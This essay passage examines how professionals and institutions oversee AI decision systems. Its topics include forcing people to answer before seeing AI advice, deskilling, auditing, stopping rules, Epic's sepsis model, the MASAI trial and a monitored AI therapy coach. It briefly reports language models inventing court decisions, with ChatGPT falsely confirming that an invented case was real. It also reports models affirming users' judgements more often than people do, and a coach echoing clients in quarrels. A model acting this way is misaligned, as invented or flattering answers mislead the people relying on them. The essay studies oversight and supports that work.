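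When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion immediately picked its wrong ingredient 64% of the time and the right ingredient 8% of the time. For the three forcing designs together, those figures were 48% and 27%. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Results did not differ significantly between the three designs, so answering first may have worked no better than making people wait.

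Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with it and 56% without it. Participants must therefore have lost about as many correct answers on questions where the AI was right as they gained on questions where it was wrong.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found much the same among professionals. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings along with the image, and eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. When the AI flagged a finding, 71% of diagnoses agreed with it among the radiologists who saw its findings from the start, compared with 65% among those who answered first.

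On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were more accurate than those who didn't when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). At face value, the gain and loss would cancel out if the AI were wrong a third of the time, but this AI was wrong about 6% of the time. These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, though they suggest that a clinic with an accurate system shouldn't expect answering first to raise its average accuracy.

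In both experiments, answering first or a similar measure made people rely less on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did little to help them tell the difference. Relying less is still a worthwhile precaution against a system that suddenly gets worse, though it didn't help in the heart-sound trial, which tested that situation.

| | Meal photographs | Dog X-rays | Heart sounds, last block |
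|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 199 people recruited online | 19 veterinary radiologists | 48 doctors and medical students |
| AI's accuracy | 75% | 94% | 0% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong and people saw its answer first | 8% | 62% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong and people answered first (or faced another forcing measure, for the meals) | 27% | 66% | 52% |

The contrast is probably due in part to how easily people could settle a disagreement with the AI. The simulated AI made mistakes by overlooking an ingredient, and it listed the ingredients it had recognised, so if rice was missing from the list, anyone could see it on the plate. A participant who heard a faint murmur when the AI reported a normal heart could only replay the recording and wonder whether she had imagined it.

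The claimed accuracy of 96% may also have mattered, because it gave participants a reason to blame themselves. Experience could be another factor, since the typical veterinary radiologist had nine years of experience and nearly half of the heart-sound participants had none. However, Schlicker and colleagues found that adjusting for experience didn't change their results.

Whether people enjoy mental effort also seems to matter. In the meal experiment, forcing helped most among those who do, and *AI Watchdog* reports that the measures in the psychiatric study failed particularly among those who don't. Requiring everyone to answer first may therefore be least useful for the staff who were most likely to copy the AI.

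### Sticking to a first answer, and the time it takes

A professional who answers first may become attached to her answer. The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 first answers after seeing the AI's. They changed only about 5% of the answers the AI disagreed with, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

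*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experts tended to favour their own judgement even over better advice, while novices followed poor advice too readily. Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's output could therefore suit a junior doctor better than a consultant, who may need more encouragement to reconsider her view than to form one.

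In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke see a deeper problem, which is that the doctor and the system still do separate analyses. She has to work backwards from the AI's conclusion to find out what might support it, with her own conclusion already in mind. They describe alternatives in which the software never makes a recommendation, but could show evidence for and against several possibilities or ask the doctor about her reasoning while she is still deciding.

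But people sometimes change their first answers after seeing the AI's output. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first scored 75% on average before they saw the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Their choice of final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. The AI gave them a written comparison of its opinion and theirs, with criticisms of each, whereas the veterinary radiologists saw only flags and percentages. How the two opinions are compared may matter as much as which comes first.

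Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85%, compared with 82% for those who answered first. The overall difference was not significant, but those who started with the AI did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%. With a system this strong, the doctors who answered first may have lost a little by holding on to their own ideas.

The evidence on time is mixed. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds on an image in either order. Among the doctors who followed the trial's instructions, those who answered first took 723 seconds per case, about 15% longer than the 631 seconds for those who had the AI from the start.

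A busy professional who has to record a judgement before seeing the AI's output can save time by entering one without much thought. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. A doctor who has to enter an estimate for 50 patients before she can see any alerts may well type "low risk" 50 times. Her hospital would then have a record of independent judgements she never made. It would probably learn more by asking her for careful estimates on five patients chosen at random.

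### Whether the skill survives

Answering first is useful only if the professional can still do the task. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study usually cited for the concern that AI may erode this ability, a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced software that detects polyps during the examination. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when working without the software. They compared the three months before it was introduced with the three months after.

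The share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), or about 60 fewer per 1,000 patients. If the drop reflects a loss of skill, it is large for doctors with this much experience, and it came quickly.

The drop may be due partly or entirely to something other than a loss of skill. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The review also mentions seasonal variation and other trends over time. The drop remained after statistical adjustment, but adjustment can only account for differences the researchers measured.

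Schlicker and colleagues suggest that independent assessments may help to preserve diagnostic skill. That is plausible, but practice works best with feedback, and comparing an answer with the AI's gives a doctor feedback that is only as accurate as the AI. In the heart-sound trial, participants' confidence fell when they compared their answers with those of a failing system, although their answers were as accurate as before. Doctors would learn more from later finding out what was actually wrong with the patient.

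For some tasks, judging the case first isn't practical. Software that marks polyps on live video does so while the doctor is still looking, and few patients would agree to a second examination so that she could do the first one unaided. A hospital could switch the software off for some procedures to keep doctors in practice. But Knowable Magazine mentions an analysis of 43 trials in which colonoscopy with AI found more polyps than conventional colonoscopy, so doctors would probably miss more polyps in the patients they examined without it.

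### Fabricated citations in court

Checking the AI's output afterwards should work best when the check is quick and gives a definite answer. For example, language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names and reference numbers. A lawyer can usually find out whether a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, which takes a minute or two and hardly any legal judgement.

Lawyers nevertheless keep citing invented cases in court filings. The first famous example was in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's injury claim against an airline in New York. His lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the lawyers had stood by the cases after the other side failed to find them.

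By 2025, the problem was well known among lawyers. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance dispute, a lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who worked it into the final text. Nobody checked the citations. About 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The retired judge handling the matter wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him, and that he found the errors when he looked up the decisions to learn more. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

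In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to add citations to motions a colleague had drafted and didn't check them. The judge removed three lawyers from the case and said that fines and public embarrassment were evidently not enough of a deterrent. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, which the High Court in London dealt with a month earlier, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. In February 2026, a US federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* over a brief with 21 invented quotations or serious misstatements.

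These rulings show that lawyers sometimes skip a check even when it is quick and decisive. At two minutes each, checking the 27 citations in *Lacey* would have taken less than an hour. The rulings can't be used to estimate how often lawyers skip the check, because a lawyer who finds an invented case and deletes it leaves no public record.

Caseworkers skip some checks because checking rarely seems worth their time, and lawyers probably skip checking the AI's output for the same reason. When several people work on a document, each can also assume that someone else has checked it.

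It would be sensible to make this check mandatory. A firm could refuse to file a document until software has matched every citation to a database, or until someone has attached a copy of each decision. Lawyers could then spend their time reading the decisions to judge whether they support the argument.

### Outputs that can be checked only by redoing the work

Even in a legal brief, some checks are much harder than others. Confirming that a cited case supports the argument may take 15 minutes, but finding a contrary decision that the software missed means doing the research again. Similarly, an accountant reviewing a forecast of unpaid debts can quickly match each figure to an invoice, but she can't judge which customers will pay without studying them herself.

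*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* separates checking the sources from judging how certain the conclusion is. It adds that a language model's next-word probabilities do not measure how likely an accounting conclusion is to be correct.

When checking an AI's output means redoing the work, the professional may as well do her own work first. A police officer who has to read a whole file to find out what an AI summary left out will spend about as long if she reads the file before the summary. If the summary omits a threat, she will then notice because she already knows about it. Forming an independent view first is probably most worthwhile in cases like this, since it adds almost no time.

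### No preparer to question

Junior staff have long prepared work for senior staff to review. Frank Ng, a retired chief executive, argues in a newspaper column that something important is lost when an AI system prepares the work instead. A reviewer can ask a human preparer how she reached a figure, what evidence she used and why she made a particular judgement, and the preparer is answerable for her part of the work. An AI system can answer the same questions, but its answers may not accurately describe how it produced the work, and it bears no consequences if the work is wrong.

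Ng compares the reviewer to a chef who has to approve a finished dish but can't tell by tasting it which ingredients someone substituted. Ng concludes that the reviewer must examine the evidence and assumptions closely enough to make the judgement her own, because she is the only accountable person left.

*Mata* supports the point about questioning an AI system, since the lawyer asked ChatGPT about something it had invented and believed the reply. The later cases complicate the point about accountability. Courts could punish the people who prepared the drafts in *Lacey* and *Johnson*, and their colleagues could have questioned them but didn't. A trusted colleague's name on a draft may even have made the others less careful.

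Some evidence also suggests that doctors like reviewing an AI system's work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) reports a randomised study of simulated text consultations. The interviewer was either an AI system called AMIE, a primary care doctor, or a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of them gave patients individual medical advice, and other doctors then reviewed the results and authorised the decisions. The reviewing doctors strongly preferred the AI's consultations, which also outperformed those of both human groups.

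This shows that an AI system can do preparatory work well. It doesn't answer Ng, because a reviewer may prefer clear, complete notes without being any better at finding the mistakes in them. The human groups also worked under restrictions designed for the AI, which may have held them back.

Because these consultations took place in writing, a reviewer could in principle read everything the patient said and check the notes against it, which partly substitutes for questioning. A reliable record of the evidence is better than an AI system's later account of its reasoning, and in some ways better than a junior colleague's memory. But the reviewer can't learn from the record why nobody asked about chest pain, whereas a junior colleague could explain the omission and would probably remember to ask the next patient.

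## Testing a system before deployment and auditing it afterwards

A junior colleague who forgot to ask about chest pain needs correcting once, but software that omits the question will do so for every patient. Doctors who each review a handful of consultations may never see the pattern, so someone has to look at many cases together. Under system-level before-and-after review, an institution tests and authorises a system before anyone relies on it, then monitors, audits and corrects it. "Before" and "after" here refer to deployment, not to the moment when a professional sees an output.

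### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, whose criticism of oversight policies came up earlier, made the best-known case for this shift in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which a law journal published in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments allow algorithms with known problems on condition that a person oversees them.
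2. People mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.
3. The problems therefore remain.
4. The promise of oversight still makes the algorithms look acceptable, and it moves the blame for any harm from agencies and vendors to frontline staff.

The written warning that Wisconsin's Supreme Court required for COMPAS scores fits this pattern. Because the warning is general, a judge can't use it to determine whether a particular defendant's score is wrong. But if she follows a bad score, she is responsible for the sentence, not the vendor.

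The second step is too strong if it means that reviewers never help. In Michigan, fraud findings that a person had reviewed were wrong much less often than fully automated ones, though still far too often. Whether review works depends on the task and the conditions. Green himself mentions one condition, that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule, in remarks about Google's spam protection quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

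This objection does not defeat his proposal, which requires evidence about each arrangement. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show that its planned oversight works. If nobody has studied that kind of oversight, the agency would have to run experiments in which people use the algorithm. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after approval. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring the system in use.

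An algorithm should be compared with the existing process rather than with perfection, since agencies may fairly complain that nobody asks for such proof from the caseworkers it would replace. The comparison is still needed because one faulty program can repeat the same mistake in every office in the country.

### Distrust, and the people around the loop

A written justification can become a formality too. Johann Laux, co-author of the classification of gates and switches, gave an example in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. A company appoints an overseer, gives her two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, and ticks a box to record that it has instructed her. The company would have to test her afterwards to find out whether the instructions work. Laux concedes that such tests are slower and more expensive than a checklist.

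Article 14 of the European AI Act doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, so a checklist could be used instead. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also points out that the Act's requirement on awareness of automation bias is difficult to enforce.

Laux bases his design for oversight on distrust of the overseers, who may lack the skill to catch errors or have reasons not to look. He therefore borrows the devices democracies use to control officials, such as limited terms, collective decisions, separate powers and a right to go to court. These devices have drawbacks. An auditor who has to hand over to someone else after a few years has less reason to please the client, but her successor starts out knowing less about the system. A second reviewer guards against one careless or corrupt person, but Laux thinks two people are too few to gain much from pooling their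 judgement.

He also sees a limit to Green's demand for evidence. Counting deaths and injuries is uncontroversial, but people disagree about what makes a decision fair, so a precise score for how well overseers protect fairness may hide a dispute about values.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that professionals' ability to oversee a system depends on their relationships with each other, with developers and with the people their decisions affect. A doctor who is unsure about a patient might once have asked a colleague. If the screen shows a confident-looking score, the doctor may not ask, and both lose a chance to learn. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so.

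Developers need to watch professionals at work, not just interview a few of them. Professionals can help select and repair data, monitor the model and explain where it conflicts with their own standards. Banks's essay doesn't test whether better relationships help catch more errors. But it suggests that before buying a system, a hospital could usefully check whether a night nurse who notices that the alerts have become strange knows whom to call, and whether that person can do anything about it.

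### Deciding whether to use AI at all

In the same podcast, Ali Shah of the consultancy Accenture advises organisations to describe the service they want to provide before discussing technology, and then to ask how the system might fail. Suppose a welfare agency with a backlog is considering software that predicts who is eligible. If most of the delays come from missing payslips, a clearer application form might clear the backlog sooner, without the oversight the software would need.

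The agency should also measure how its caseworkers perform now, including how often they are wrong and how long claimants wait, because it can't collect those figures once staff have changed the way they work.

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and lenders that score people's creditworthiness, to assess how certain high-risk systems would affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight, but it doesn't have to show that the oversight works.

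### Local testing and the Epic sepsis model

A system can test well for its provider and badly for the hospital that buys it. Epic, a company that supplies electronic health records to many US hospitals, included a model that warned of sepsis. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test in JAMA Internal Medicine, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. With an alert threshold in the range Epic recommended, the results were as follows:

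| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics promptly, the patients for whom an alert is most useful. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model ranked the patient with sepsis as higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

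These results are from an older version of the model. In 2022, Epic released a revised model with a different definition of sepsis, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before use. Hospitals therefore can't judge the current version by Wong's figures, but the figures give them a reason to test it themselves.

Researchers have also become stricter about when the predictions they count were made. In a 2024 study of Epic's model by Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 53% when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected sepsis. Much of the apparent accuracy seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

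A hospital can test a model safely by recording its alerts without showing them to anyone, then comparing them with what happened to the patients. On the invented ward from earlier, about 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate, so the hospital could estimate the model's 80% sensitivity only to within plus or minus 11 percentage points or so. Testing on 4,000 patients would halve that margin.

### Testing people and system together in MASAI

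A silent test can't show what doctors will do when they see the output. To learn that, the hospital needs a trial in which doctors use the system, and the best example so far comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden.

Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram in Sweden. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, on higher-risk images, the areas the software had marked.

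The researchers published the last of these results in The Lancet in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women recalled for more tests | 1.5% | 1.4% |

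Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. But finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have harmed the woman. The cancers that appear between screenings are a better test because they include those the radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure only if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in these cancers. There were 12% fewer, with a plausible range from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore shows that less reading did not make screening much worse by this measure, but it does not show whether screening improved.

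The trial strongly supports the improved version of the reliability argument, which is based on testing doctors and the system together. Nobody had to explain how the software reached its scores. But a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't justify removing radiologists. It also doesn't show what would happen with other software, or in a country where only one radiologist reads each image.

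Few institutions could copy this trial, because its results came almost five years after the first women joined in April 2021. In that time, a company might replace its software more than once. A bank or welfare agency could still run a smaller version by randomly assigning cases to the old and new procedures and having experienced staff judge a sample of the decisions without knowing which procedure produced them.

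### Limits and stopping rules

Before deployment, the institution should also decide what the system may not do and what would lead it to switch the system off. These rules are easier to agree on before budgets and careers depend on the system. This is the anticipatory oversight described earlier.

Choosing a stopping rule requires calculating how often it would produce false alarms and how often it would miss a real decline. Suppose the ward sees 1,000 patients a month and normally gets 135 alerts, of which about 30% are right. If the hospital suspended the model whenever fewer than 25% of a month's alerts were right, chance alone would trigger the rule in about one month in nine. A 20% limit would almost never produce a false alarm, but if the share of correct alerts really fell to 22%, that limit would detect the decline in only about a quarter of months.

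The hospital could investigate below 25% and suspend the model below 20%. It should also name the person who can suspend the model, and make sure she can do so at night.

### Monitoring, incident reports and the law

Some signs of trouble appear within days. If the ward's alerts rise from 135 to 250 a month after the hospital installs new monitors, an engineer can see the increase long before anyone knows how the patients fared. Outcomes can also be misleading, because a correct alert looks false when treatment prevents what it predicted.

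Incident reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. A nurse might report, for example, that the software mixed up two patients with the same surname. But staff report only what they notice, and they report less if they expect blame. A month with few reports may mean that the system is working or that staff have stopped filing them.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. Under Article 73, providers must generally report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days of learning about them, or within 10 days if someone has died. Narrower rules apply to medical devices, which have their own reporting system. Hospitals and other deployers must pass on what they find, because providers rarely see what happens where their systems are used. Like the Act's other high-risk duties,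 these do not apply yet.

### How many cases an audit has to read

Audits look for faults that nobody has reported. If a fault affects a share p of cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none of them is

(1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 1% of cases, an auditor who reads 300 randomly chosen cases has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, because the chance that none of the 300 has the fault is 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, she needs to read about 3 / p cases for that level of confidence, where p is the proportion of cases with the fault.

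If a fault affects 1% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of the total, such as self-employed claimants, it affects only 0.05% of all cases.

| Where the fault occurs | Share of all cases | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of all cases | 10% | About 30 |
| 1% of all cases | 1% | About 300 |
| 1% of cases in a group that makes up 5% of the total | 0.05% | About 6,000 |

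At ten minutes a case, reviewing 300 cases takes 50 hours and reviewing 6,000 takes 1,000. If the auditor sampled only self-employed claimants, 300 cases would again be enough. But she would have to suspect a problem with that group's cases in advance, and the agency would have to record who belongs to it. Many organisations don't record ethnicity or disability, so some of the most important groups are the hardest to sample.

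These figures are also correct only if she recognises every fault she reads. If she spots only half, she needs to read twice as many cases. A reviewer who has to redo the work to find an omission may well spot fewer than half.

An audit can find no errors in a sample even when the system has made many. If an agency sends 10,000 letters a month and an auditor checks 300 of them and finds no errors, as many as 100 people could plausibly still have received an incorrect letter.

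Where the sample comes from also matters. On the ward, auditing only the 135 alerts would miss the ten patients who deteriorated without an alert. A random sample of 300 of the 865 patients with no alert would probably include three or four of those ten.

### Appeals and withdrawal

Affected people know things that auditors don't. A claimant, for example, can see at once that the agency has her income wrong. To appeal, she needs to know that there was a decision, why it went against her and how to object. Someone with the power to change the decision then has to reconsider the evidence, because running the same data through the same system will usually give the same answer.

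Appeals are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses benefits to 100 people in each of two towns. In one, a free advice centre helps 30 of them to appeal, while in the other only 5 do. Counting appeals would make the first town appear to have six times as many errors. Appeals also tend to miss errors in the applicant's favour, because people who wrongly receive a benefit have no reason to complain.

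An agency should treat a successful appeal as a sign that other decisions may contain the same error. If one claimant wins because the software counted a student loan as income, staff can find every other claimant with a student loan and correct the decisions in their cases without waiting for them to appeal. Otherwise, corrections go mainly to people with the time and confidence to complain.

Sometimes the right response is to withdraw the system, but this is only realistic if the work can go on without it. After a few years, the agency may have fewer caseworkers, and some may never have decided a claim unaided. Having one office work without the software for a week each year would show whether the agency could still withdraw it.

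### Reviewing a sample of conversations

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes a system that puts much of this into practice. Grow Therapy, a US company, gives therapy clients an AI coach between sessions. Over about ten months, clients had 352,649 conversations with it, far too many for clinicians to read.

Before release, psychologists barred the AI coach from diagnosing, recommending medication or handling a crisis. The team then tested it in simulated conversations, including one in which a client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking extra doses of his medication. When the team changes the coach's instructions, it repeats the tests and compares the new version with the old one in live use.

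A second language model monitors each conversation for signs of danger. If it finds a serious one, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Afterwards, another automated check scores every conversation. Clinicians read some of them, prioritizing those with safety events, low scores or unusual length, and also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

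The clinicians found faults that would have been hard to see in a single conversation. The software was sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the threshold. The coach also tended to side with the client in quarrels, because it retained so much of the client's account that it began to echo it. Engineers shortened its memory, and Scult and colleagues say later evaluation confirmed both improvements.

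Clinicians confirmed problems in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones. The flags are therefore useful, but most of the problems could still be in unflagged conversations. Suppose the software flags 5% of 350,000 conversations, and that 8% of flagged conversations and 2% of the rest have a problem. Then 1,400 flagged conversations and 6,650 unflagged ones would have a problem. At a ratio of four to one, the software would have to flag a fifth of all conversations to catch half of the problems.

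The company also has an interest in the result, since three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it. They report that clients' language became more positive by the end of 61.9% of conversations. However, an automated system made that judgement, and people often sound more cheerful when they say goodbye. The paper provides stronger evidence that sampling can find faults than that the coach is safe.

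Reading samples can also be dull. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students on a statistics course. The tutors found the task repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. A filter for choosing conversations and a way to share examples with each other improved the work, but the tutors still didn't know whether their comments had any effect. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, but it would take an employer little effort to tell reviewers what happened to the faults they reported.

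### Where system-level review is weakest

Audits come too late for the people whose cases reveal the fault. If 1% of an agency's 10,000 monthly letters are wrong, 100 people receive a wrong letter before the monthly audit begins. Starting with 500 letters would reduce that to about five people, and the agency can reopen the affected cases afterwards. But some harm can't be undone, such as the harm from a missed cancer or an eviction. Compensation is also uncertain. The EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and Wilson and colleagues note that even the draft left claimants to prove what had caused the harm, which is difficult.

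Nobody ever learns whether some decisions were right. A bank sees which borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It can find out by approving a small random share of them and accepting some losses. A court can't release dangerous prisoners at random to get better data. It could ask several experienced people to judge the same files independently, but this measures whether the system agrees with experts, who may share its mistakes.

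Model updates can complicate even a well-run audit. A clinic with 100 cases a month needs three months to collect a sample of 300, and if the provider changes the model every month, that sample mixes results from three different versions. A contract can require the provider to announce changes and let the clinic keep the old version until it has rerun its tests on a fixed set of cases. If the provider refuses these terms, the clinic's original approval soon provides little assurance about the version in use.

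Auditors can't do much without access to logs, inputs and a working copy of the system. A provider that picks and pays its auditor may get a friendly report. Buyers have the most leverage before they sign, so they should put access rights in the contract. Outsiders can still learn something by submitting matched test applications that differ in one detail, but this doesn't work if the system uses records they can't create.

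General-purpose tools are the hardest to authorise, because there may be no fixed task to test. A police force that approves a chatbot for summarising meetings may find officers using it to assess threats. The best response is to approve particular uses rather than the tool itself. Grow Therapy's coach runs on a general language model, but it has a defined role that psychologists could test. Limiting approval in this way gives up some of the flexibility people buy such tools for, and the force still has to check its logs for unapproved uses.

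None of these replies fully protects the individual, which is a good reason to keep some case-by-case review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) offers some guidance on which cases to choose. In its workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline marks and the system's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded how participants experienced the work, not whether they caught more errors, but 15 seconds is clearly too short to mark an exam answer properly.

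The welfare agency could similarly hold back 600 of its 10,000 monthly letters until a caseworker has read the full file behind each one. It could choose those that would stop someone's only income, those close to the threshold and those with unusual data. It could then audit a random 300 of the others. The agency would learn from the random files what its rules for choosing the 600 had missed. At 20 minutes a file, this would take 300 hours a month, compared with 3,333 hours to read every file.
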